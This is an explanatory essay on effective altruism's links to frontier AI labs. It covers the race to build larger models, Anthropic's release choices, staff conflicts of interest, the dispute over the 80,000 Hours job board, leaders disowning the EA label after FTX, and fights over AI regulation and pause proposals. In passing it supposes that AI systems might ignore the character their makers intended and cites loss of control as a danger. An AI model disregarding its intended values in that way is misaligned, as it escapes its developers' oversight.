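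Ellen also disputes that another company would soon have done the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, but its leaders rejected a plan to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. Ellen guesses that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier.

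The guess may be too high, but there is good evidence that rivals waited, so "someone would have built it anyway" is a poor excuse for building it in 2019. Effective altruism is harder to blame. Ellen acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling. Alec Radford created the first GPT, and Altman wanted the biggest model he could get. None of the three has a known EA tie. Still, Amodei wanted large models partly for alignment research, an approach Hao connects with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. To that extent, the idea of building AI to make it safe did speed up its development.

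Much the same happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published the technique in 2017 as a way to communicate complex goals to AI systems. It gave developers more control over their models, but also made the models much easier to sell.

Christiano has defended the labs' early speed. He argues that if they had gone slower, the world would have kept making chips, and a later lab could have used them all at once in a sudden and disruptive leap. In hindsight, he guesses that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety work a delay would have allowed. Ellen replies that when labs buy more chips, manufacturers make more. Both effects are real, but neither writer offers the good model of the chip market needed to tell which was larger.

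Holden Karnofsky told Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours' podcast, in July 2025 that he expected AI progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would like to slow down but none dares to while the others keep going, and so they consider any lab that races part of the problem. Karnofsky said this explains almost nothing about AI, because too many of the people racing do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If Anthropic dropped out, he thought, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire.

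He may be right about 2025, but some of those eager rivals entered the race only after ChatGPT showed that it could be profitable. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his own chief executive's later proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, reports his view that "we owe it to humanity to try". A plan for labs to slow down together makes little sense unless some of them want to. Amodei proposes that the more trustworthy companies agree on standards first, leaving the rest little choice but to follow. So the race may be a coordination problem for only some labs.

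MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, rejects the argument because it believes nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. It therefore believes that one built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however careful its makers were. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development instead of relying on any company to do it well.

Joe Carlsmith agrees with much of this, although he works at Anthropic. He thinks no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try, including Anthropic. But he points out that a pause only buys time, which researchers must use to learn how to make AI safe, and that they can start that work now, inside the labs. He disagrees with MIRI largely about how much researchers can learn from today's models about much stronger ones. If they can learn very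 little, a careful lab's research may do harm by making people feel safer than they are.

### Does a careful lab stay careful?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is some of the best evidence that its founders meant what they said, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and won the fame and customers that Claude might have had. The delay did much less to slow the industry, by some months at most, since OpenAI released ChatGPT well within a year of Claude's training.

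Several people thought Anthropic would keep holding back. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, got the impression from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a discussion of a later Anthropic model. The same discussion describes this as the feeling around Anthropic in 2022 rather than a firm public commitment. Some employees have since said it was the strategy at the time, not a promise.

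The strategy did not last. In spring 2023 Anthropic told investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. By Anthropic's account, Claude 3 Opus advanced the frontier in March 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2026 METR, which tests how long a task AI models can handle, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR could measure.

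The argument for a careful lab requires the lab to be at the frontier or close behind, so reaching the frontier is consistent with it. But a company that overtakes the leaders puts more pressure on them than one slightly behind, so Anthropic has to do more good now than in 2022 to make up for the harm. Whatever Amodei told Moskovitz, one of the company's backers had misjudged how it would behave, which should worry anyone who supports a lab because of its leaders' intentions.

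Karnofsky told Wiblin that a few years earlier he had not been sure a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He thought Anthropic was doing both, but said this might not last. About seven months later, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Ellen thinks Anthropic has been reckless in releasing models, though less so than OpenAI.

Amodei's call to slow down is the closest Anthropic has come to sounding the alarm. In July 2025 he said he saw no evidence that people would be unable to control the technology. By September 2026 he was convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough by itself, because AI had been advancing "drastically" fast since about the summer. He changed his mind in public and against his company's commercial interest, but Anthropic had also helped to produce the speed he was complaining about.

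### Do rivals copy the safeguards?

Karnofsky describes three ways a competitive lab can reduce risk that outsiders either can't use or can't use nearly as well. The lab can make safety measures so cheap that other companies adopt them. It can attract staff by being responsible, which pushes rivals to improve. And it can tell the world what the most powerful models do in practice.

He compares the cheap measures to cage-free eggs. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and once a few had agreed, others quickly followed. He estimates that companies have kept perhaps half or more of those pledges. He considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme, and it worked because the change helped the hens but cost the companies little.

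The spread of safety frameworks fits this pattern. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy apparently influenced the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted over the following year. ARC Evals had devised the format without being a frontier lab, but a frontier lab probably had to adopt it first for rivals to take it seriously.

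Demanding safeguards have not spread in the same way. A promise to stop work is about the most demanding one a lab can make, and Anthropic itself gave up the unconditional version. Some easier safeguards might have appeared without a careful lab. Ellen argues that customers and regulators would have forced any company to train its chatbot to behave, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, alarmed the public. Even if labs copy each other's safeguards, Karnofsky sees no way to get the risk really low without government rules that bind every company.

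Warnings from labs do reach more people. Amodei's call for a slowdown made international news (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026), while MIRI had been giving similar warnings for years to a much smaller audience. But the labs' leaders have not always wanted to inform the public. In early 2016, in the house they shared, Amodei and Karnofsky argued with Brockman about how to build AI. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Brockman wanted to tell all Americans what was coming. The other two doubted that this was wise, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first.

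### Can people judge a company that pays them?

Carlsmith explains his decision to join Anthropic by saying he thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because it can study the best models, share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He is less sure of this than he would like, but his reasons for joining do not depend on trusting the company completely, and he also thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful company. He works on Claude's character, and he concedes that this may not address the main danger, which could come from AI systems that ignore the character their makers intended.

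Carlsmith decided to accept shares in the company, at least for now. He wanted money to give away, help his family, pay for his own projects and be free to change jobs. One reader objected that someone who helps to judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, and said he would give up the shares if he later came to think he should.

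Giving shares to charity only partly solves the problem, because the donor still wants them to be worth a lot. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of theirs made this point, but thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job distorted their judgement far more than the shares did. If so, paying safety staff entirely in cash would leave most of the bias in place, though it would help outsiders trust them.

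Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so he would have a large financial interest in the company wherever he worked. He told Wiblin that this was one reason to join, since he could not offer a non-profit the neutrality it needs. That argument is reasonable for him, but it applies to very few other people.

Some people have resisted the pressure, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But someone whose judgement has slowly shifted does not resign, and may not notice the shift. The best available check is to compare what people wrote before joining a lab with what they say later. Carlsmith made this easier than most people do by publishing his estimate of the danger and his doubts about Anthropic just before he started work there.

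80,000 Hours warns readers about "golden handcuffs", pay so high that people stay longer than they think they should. It advises anyone who joins a lab to be ready to quit and to keep friends whose income does not depend on the company. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A lab usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so the person hired for harmful work probably makes the harm worse.

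### The quarrel over 80,000 Hours' job board

In the summer of 2024, a critic on the EA Forum asked 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. By then, OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team and its exit agreements were public. The critic accepted that some individuals might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a public job board could not select for these. The critic also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, though less firmly.

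The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had dropped OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety, keeping only those in security and direct safety work. Its listings for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind carried notes linking to its advice about working at such companies, and it reworded its disclaimers after the complaint.

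This was a real change from that February, when a member of 80,000 Hours' staff had written that even non-safety jobs at a lab could be the best next step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing them. Critics still asked how 80,000 Hours could tell real alignment work from ordinary product work with "alignment" in the title, since it relied largely on OpenAI's own descriptions of the teams. Another objector asked who would do valuable safety work at OpenAI but hear about the job only through the job board. That question is hard to answer because OpenAI is the most famous AI company in the world, though a listing might still persuade a good candidate who was hesitating.

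In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) said that events in the previous year had made the organisation more worried about such jobs. Its revised advice, still on its website in September 2026, is "it's complicated". It recommends safety, security and some policy jobs to people who suit them. It suggests avoiding work on more powerful models, and jobs in sales, marketing or general operations, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. A footnote discloses Karnofsky's ties to the organisation's largest funder and to Anthropic.

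80,000 Hours has since become more convinced that AI matters most. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within five years. About 88% of the board's users were already clicking only or mostly on AI jobs. The next month, a long-standing critic of the board complained that it was misleading again. The critic had originally objected that users could not tell which jobs were listed for the good they would do directly and which only for the experience they offered.

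The organisation now also advises people already working at the labs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges them to use their rare expertise and influence, which "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. One is a group of current employees who challenged the company's political activities and won some commitments. The other two are Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, a former governance lead who is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both had to leave OpenAI to do the work the piece praises.

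## Why lab leaders and staff disown the label

Effective altruists helped many people join the labs, but hardly any of the labs' leaders will call themselves effective altruists. The most obvious reason is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. The collapse cannot explain every case, because some leaders never used the label and others may have changed their minds.

### How FTX damaged the name

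Sam Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement began when he was a student and William MacAskill told him about "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017, and then founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, which hired many of its first staff from EA circles. He started FTX in 2019. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, promised well over $100 million to longtermist projects.

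That November, a news report revealed that much of Alameda's wealth was in a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Scharpf puts the fraud at $8 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

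People don't usually blame charities for a rich donor's crimes, but they blamed EA for Bankman-Fried's because he had used its reasoning to explain why he wanted to be rich. Critics could say that caring only about consequences leads to fraud. MacAskill replied that he and other effective altruists had warned in print against breaking ordinary moral rules for the greater good. The critics and MacAskill can both be right, but an executive who used the label after 2022 could expect questions about Bankman-Fried. Those questions were more awkward at Anthropic because FTX had been one of its largest investors.

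The FTX scandal still gets public attention. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, Netflix released *The Altruists*, a series about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda.

FTX had already made effective altruists look dishonest when the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 made them look, to founders and investors, like people who would wreck a company for an idea. One participant on the EA Forum wrote that people in AI and technology widely believe the OpenAI directors acted for EA reasons, and added that this belief was false. The evidence for it is thin, but a lab seeking investment still has to take it into account.

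### Four things a denial can mean

"I'm not an effective altruist" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would support each of them.

| What the speaker means | What would support it |
|---|---|
| I never belonged | No pledge, EA job or use of the name before the denial |
| I have changed my mind | Earlier use of the name, and an account of which ideas the speaker gave up and when |
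| I hold the ideas but reject the name | Refusing the name even before November 2022, when using it cost little |
| I belong, but it costs too much to say so | Using the name in private, or denials that began only after a scandal |

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same person. Someone who lost enthusiasm for the movement in 2021 had an extra reason to say so in 2023. The date of a denial is of limited help in telling the reasons apart, because hardly any journalists asked AI executives about effective altruism before 2022. Someone who first disowned the label in 2023 may simply not have been asked earlier.

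People can also have honest reasons to refuse a label that fits them. The investor and essayist Paul Graham advised people to keep their identity small, arguing that they reason badly about anything they make part of it. Many people in AI safety know that advice. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit and attended an EA conference in October 2026, said that the movement was about values and not identity, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). If so, people can share those values without calling themselves effective altruists.

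### Altman and the Amodeis

Altman's case is the simplest because he never joined the movement. He is not known to have taken an EA pledge, held an EA job or called himself an effective altruist. By November 2023 he had called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement" with "very weird emergent behavior", according to the *Wall Street Journal*. He was not rejecting its main worry about AI, which he had voiced himself in 2015 and again in 2023.

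Dario Amodei has a much longer history with the movement. He was the 43rd person to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, which started with 23 members in 2009, so he probably signed before anyone had chosen the name "effective altruism". In June 2010, also before the movement had its name, he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the first because he thought an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", though Shultz reports that he later changed his mind. This kind of arithmetic is characteristic of effective altruism, though Shultz finds it repellent.

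Some of his colleagues have similar records. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, was the 67th person to sign the pledge. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has also signed it. Ben Mann, another co-founder, called himself an effective altruist in a 2019 post. His post is the best evidence of the four because he used the label itself, at a time when it did him no harm.

Signing the pledge is weaker evidence, since those who signed in the first year or two were mostly thinking about global poverty. The 46th signatory has since said the movement got too stupid for him years ago.

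In July 2023 Amodei told a *New York Times* podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". This statement comes closest to accepting the ideas while rejecting the name. He made it eight months after FTX failed, so he may also have been thinking of the harm the label could do to his reputation. The OpenAI crisis came four months later and the Trump administration turned on the movement three years later, so neither can explain why he first refused the label.

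Reports differ on how far his later denials go. In September 2026 Axios reported that he had insisted in interviews that he was not a member. Stock wrote in November that he denies current affiliation. An AFP article that eNCA published that month says he "now distances himself", but its photo caption says he denies any link.

These claims differ. EA has no general membership list, so almost anyone can truthfully say they are not a member. Amodei could also be right that he has no current affiliation, depending on whether a pledge and a family tie through his brother-in-law count as one. Denying any link at all would be false, but that denial comes from a caption, and his own words in 2023 were much milder.

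If he has changed his mind, he has not said publicly which of the movement's ideas he gave up. He and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so he evidently still believes in giving on a large scale. But that belief is common among rich Americans with no ties to effective altruism, so it is weak evidence that he still reasons as he did in 2010.

### Was Anthropic candid?

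The quarrel over Anthropic's honesty began with a *Wired* profile of the company in March 2025. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with "that terminology" and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

A writer on the EA Forum replied by listing Anthropic's ties to EA: the early pledges, the investors, the trustees and the shared house. The writer complained that the two answers made a close connection sound distant, when Anthropic could just have said that many of its staff were motivated by EA principles. The writer did not ask Anthropic to call itself an EA organisation, and accepted that the Amodeis were free not to use the name. But the writer argued that a company that was evasive about facts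 anyone could look up might be evasive about more important things later.

Daniela Amodei's remark about terminology is probably true. She and Holden Karnofsky wrote on their wedding website in 2017 that they were "both excited about effective altruism", but people can be excited about effective altruism without calling themselves effective altruists.

Her remark that she was not the expert is harder to defend. A commenter fairly objected that marrying an expert does not make someone an expert, so the remark can be defended as literally true. But most readers would take it to mean that she knew little about the subject, which is the wrong impression, since she had known GiveWell's co-founder for years and shared his enthusiasm.

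Her claim that the term was outdated is the weakest. When she made it, Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the trustees with power over Anthropic's board, and the centre was still running conferences under the effective altruism name. In October 2026, *The Economist* put effective altruism on its cover.

The most useful defence of Anthropic on the Forum came from an employee who identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. The employee thought EA had influenced Anthropic far more than almost any other large company, though far less than an actual EA organisation. The employee would not have made the statements quoted in *Wired* and thought that, on their own, they gave "a pretty misleading picture". But the employee also thought it very hard to look good when a journalist is searching old statements for signs of hypocrisy,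 and found many of the comments uncharitable.

Another defender pointed out that the whole case was based on 44 quoted words, and that the article itself had told readers about the ties of Anthropic's early investors. The original writer answered that the journalist, not the company, had supplied those facts. That is right, and it weakens the defence, but it does not show that either woman was trying to hide anything. *Wired* did not print the exact questions, and people often word things badly when they speak without preparation.

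Other commenters doubted that two answers in one article amounted to a pattern, which the post's title had implied by borrowing the OpenAI board's phrase about Altman not being "consistently candid". One participant was puzzled that anyone was surprised. This person argued that nearly every executive of a company that size speaks in public-relations language, and that effective altruists should stop assuming that people who share their ideals will resist the pull of money and power. The participant still thought the behavior was wrong, even if it was predictable.

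Some thought it unfair to quote a wedding website. A participant who had tried to hire leaders for EA organisations said several candidates had turned down jobs because they did not want strangers on the Forum scrutinising their private lives. Others answered that hundreds of guests could read such a site, and that the views of someone running a leading AI company are the public's business. The second group seems right on this narrow question. The website matters only because it bears on what she told a journalist, and nobody was criticising the wedding.

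Both answers were misleading, but they are weak evidence of a company policy to deceive. Only one of Daniela Amodei's three remarks was wrong. Askell's remark about the company's "theme" was an opinion, and she still mentions her pledge on her website, which she would be unlikely to do if she were hiding it. The case for a deliberate strategy is stronger now than in 2025, because Axios reports that Anthropic has been working to distance itself from the movement. That doesn't mean the company is lying, but it gives people a reason to check what it says about its history.

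A different complaint on the Forum was that Anthropic had drawn staff and money from a community that other people had built, and that fewer people would bother to maintain that community if everyone who benefited kept quiet about it. A critic replied that Anthropic gives a great deal back through its safety research and the returns its early investors made. The first commenter partly conceded, but still thought the community gets less support than it should because people do not know how useful it has been to organisations like Anthropic.

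One commenter thought EA should distance itself from Anthropic, by keeping it out of EA conferences and off the 80,000 Hours job board, because the company was pushing AI forward. Much of the fiercest opposition to Anthropic comes from people with EA ties. Anthropic's leaders may avoid the label because many of the people who use it think they should stop what they are doing.

### "EA-adjacent"

Below the top level, staff often describe themselves as "EA-adjacent". This usually means that they share many of the movement's ideas, have friends in it and perhaps once received a grant from it, but do not want the label. Shultz, a critic, sorts Anthropic's newly rich employees into open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and people who are merely curious.

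"EA-adjacent" can be an accurate description of an engineer who reads the EA Forum, gives 3% of their salary to bednets and has never been to a meeting. It is less accurate for someone who signed the pledge, worked for an EA organisation and goes to the conferences every year. Asking which of these things a person has done is more informative than arguing over the term.

Some effective altruists think that disowning the label has further damaged the movement's name. One wrote on the Forum that FTX had hurt the name, but that much of the damage came from individuals' cautious reaction to it. Each person who drops the label avoids a small risk, but the movement loses someone others would have been glad to be associated with. Those who keep the label are then a less representative group, which gives the next person more reason to drop it. Another participant argued that evasive answers confirm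 critics' suspicions, and that anyone who has left the movement should say so and explain what changed.

This advice is good for the movement, but the individuals who follow it take on the risk while the benefit goes mostly to others. A junior policy researcher at a lab, who may have to meet officials hostile to effective altruism, gains very little by volunteering the information. Outsiders have a stronger claim to know what shaped a chief executive's views, and a chief executive would also find it harder to keep the information private.

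### Open Philanthropy's new name

When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, some people saw the change as another attempt to distance itself from effective altruism. The organisation said it changed its name because it wanted to work with many donors, after years of mainly advising Moskovitz and Tuna. It said it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and it reorganised its programmes into funds that outside donors could join.

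Open Philanthropy's stated reason for changing its name is believable, because it also changed how it worked. The old name didn't mention effective altruism, so dropping it would not remove the organisation's association with the movement.

The renaming of one of the grantmaker's teams is a smaller change but better evidence of distancing. The team, which funded much of the route into AI safety careers, used to be called Effective Altruism Community Growth. By 2024 the grantmaker had renamed it Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The new name left out the movement but also described the work more accurately, since many of the people the team supported were interested in AI and not in EA. The grantmaker could therefore have chosen it to avoid the label, to be accurate, or both. It continued to fund EA groups, so any distancing affected its wording far more than its grants.

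The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose name leaves it little choice, has gone the other way and set out to rebuild the brand.

### How bad is the name's reputation now?

Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists within weeks of FTX's collapse. Satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, and about three in ten respondents had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Most respondents were still fairly satisfied, but the survey probably understated the damage somewhat, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to fill it in.

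AFP reports that the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Robinson told the agency in November 2026 that "we're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference the month before. He runs the organisation that holds the conference, so longer-term figures from an independent source would be stronger evidence.

Giving What We Can's count of its pledgers is more precise, but it's a poor measure of how the movement has fared since FTX. The pledge is for life, so the total can keep rising while active membership falls, and it may include early signatories who no longer want anything to do with EA.

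The name "effective altruism" may matter less outside the movement than its members think. One participant in the Forum dispute guessed that only about 20% of people in technology had heard of it, and that most of those gave it very little thought. Another thought that a larger share of people working on AI in Silicon Valley had heard of it, and that they often had a bad opinion of it. Neither had data. If both are roughly right, the label harms an AI executive far more than a doctor, because the people who know and dislike it include the executive's investors and possible recruits.

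The name has become much better known since September 2026, when, as Scribner reported, senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking it. Robinson welcomes some of the attention, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He objects to equating EA with AI safety, and says global health still gets much more of the movement's money. Dario Amodei does not benefit from the attention in the way Robinson does. A memo that circulated in the White House that month named him and his sister among the people who built the EA network, three years after he first said he was not an effective altruist.

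## Disputes over regulation between safety advocates and the labs

The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 were largely about regulation. Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit fears about AI before Congress acts on those fears. By then, people with EA ties had disagreed about regulation for more than two years. Some helped promote bills, some worked for a lab that asked legislators to weaken one, and some wanted governments to stop the labs altogether.

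### From voluntary promises to a halt

Proposals for governing AI differ mainly in how much they leave to the labs:

- Under voluntary policies, each lab writes its own safety rules and can change them.
- Under transparency laws, a lab must publish its rules and report serious incidents, but it still decides which models are safe to release.
- Under liability or licensing, a lab must pay for a disaster that its carelessness caused, or get approval before it releases a model.
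- Under a halt, nobody may build more powerful models until there is good evidence that they can do so safely.

| Who | Earlier position | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lukewarm support for a liability bill (2024), then transparency laws (2025) | Compulsory testing, government power to block releases and a legal limit on the pace of development, but no halt |
| OpenAI | Federal licensing (2023), then opposition to California's liability bill (2024) | Altman supports slowing down |
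| Google DeepMind | Google opposed the same bill (2024) and asked for federal rules to replace state ones (2025) | Hassabis supports slowing down |
| EA-funded policy groups | Liability (2024), then transparency laws (2025) | Mostly binding safety rules, with some support for a halt |
| PauseAI | A halt, since its founding in 2023 | Unchanged |
| MIRI | Mainly technical research, then a halt (from 2023) | Unchanged |

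Anthropic attributes its shift to changes in the evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. He says laws written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic settled on transparency. He thinks the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found ended that uncertainty.

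He now wants the government to regulate AI models somewhat like aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder.

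OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, but a year later OpenAI opposed a state bill that did not require licences. Google usually speaks for Google DeepMind on legislation, so Hassabis's personal views do not reliably indicate what the company lobbies for.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill was tied to EA through one of its sponsors, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy.

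The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, pay for yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

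In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the bill as it then stood, California's attorney general could, for example, immediately sue a lab that skipped its tests for biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the state to concentrate on labs that caused a catastrophe, and to consider the quality of a lab's safety plan when deciding whether it had been careless. It also wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

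Anthropic argued that officials would probably prescribe the wrong precautions because the field was so young. That worry was reasonable, but liability after the event is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for the damage caused by a pandemic and its executives may not expect to face the lawsuit.

Legislators made many of the changes in August. They dropped the agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then helped the bill by writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this and still found parts of it worrying.

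OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 the same week. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were, and that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions. Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, said that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once a bill was proposed.

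Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs, some from companies lobbying against it.

EA-funded advocates got SB 1047 through both houses of the legislature despite opposition from most of the industry, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting.

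### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later became an Anthropic trustee. The group recommended transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around it.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits or stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model.

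Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. The bill also had a tie to EA through one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had run Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. OpenAI did not oppose the bill as openly as it had opposed its predecessor, SB 1047. It suggested that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

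In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The law still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up a state office to oversee them.

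Amodei lists the RAISE Act, SB 53 and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. The list leaves out that his co-founder Jack Clark had publicly criticised an earlier, stronger version of New York's RAISE Act as too broad and its fines as a danger to smaller companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version that Hochul signed.

In both states, Anthropic gave its full support only to a weaker law than advocates had first wanted. It was either moderating good ideas so that they could pass or endorsing rules that mostly described what it already did, and SB 53 fits both explanations. The law required little change from Anthropic, which had published a safety framework since 2023, but it also made it illegal for Anthropic and its rivals to stop publishing one.

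### The fight over preemption

A federal law can override, or "preempt", state laws on the same subject. The labs have an understandable reason to want one set of rules instead of fifty. Their critics reply that Congress might cancel the states' rules and put almost nothing in their place.

OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to preempt state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei criticized the moratorium in the *New York Times* as far too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard instead. Many state officials, including Republicans, also opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

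Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Much of the resistance, including EPIC's, comes from people worried about privacy, jobs or children, who may have no interest in EA or existential risk.

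In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in the House. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

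A Senate draft in September went further on safety. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws. This was close to what Anthropic had asked for in June. Safety advocates had a harder choice than in 2025, when Congress had offered them nothing in return for giving up state laws.

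Neither draft had become law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) expects any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

### Campaigns for a pause

PauseAI and MIRI consider most of these bills far too weak. PauseAI organises protests and lobbies for an international treaty. In a 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and his institute, MIRI, has since focused on persuading the public and governments. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement under which countries, led by the United States and China, would cap the size of training runs and monitor large stocks of chips. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence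 until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

Because a treaty of this kind would bind every lab, it avoids the objection that a careful lab would only hand the lead to a careless one. It would be hard to enforce, because governments would have to find hidden data centres and agree on what to do about a country that cheated. Both tasks get harder as developers learn to train strong models with fewer chips.

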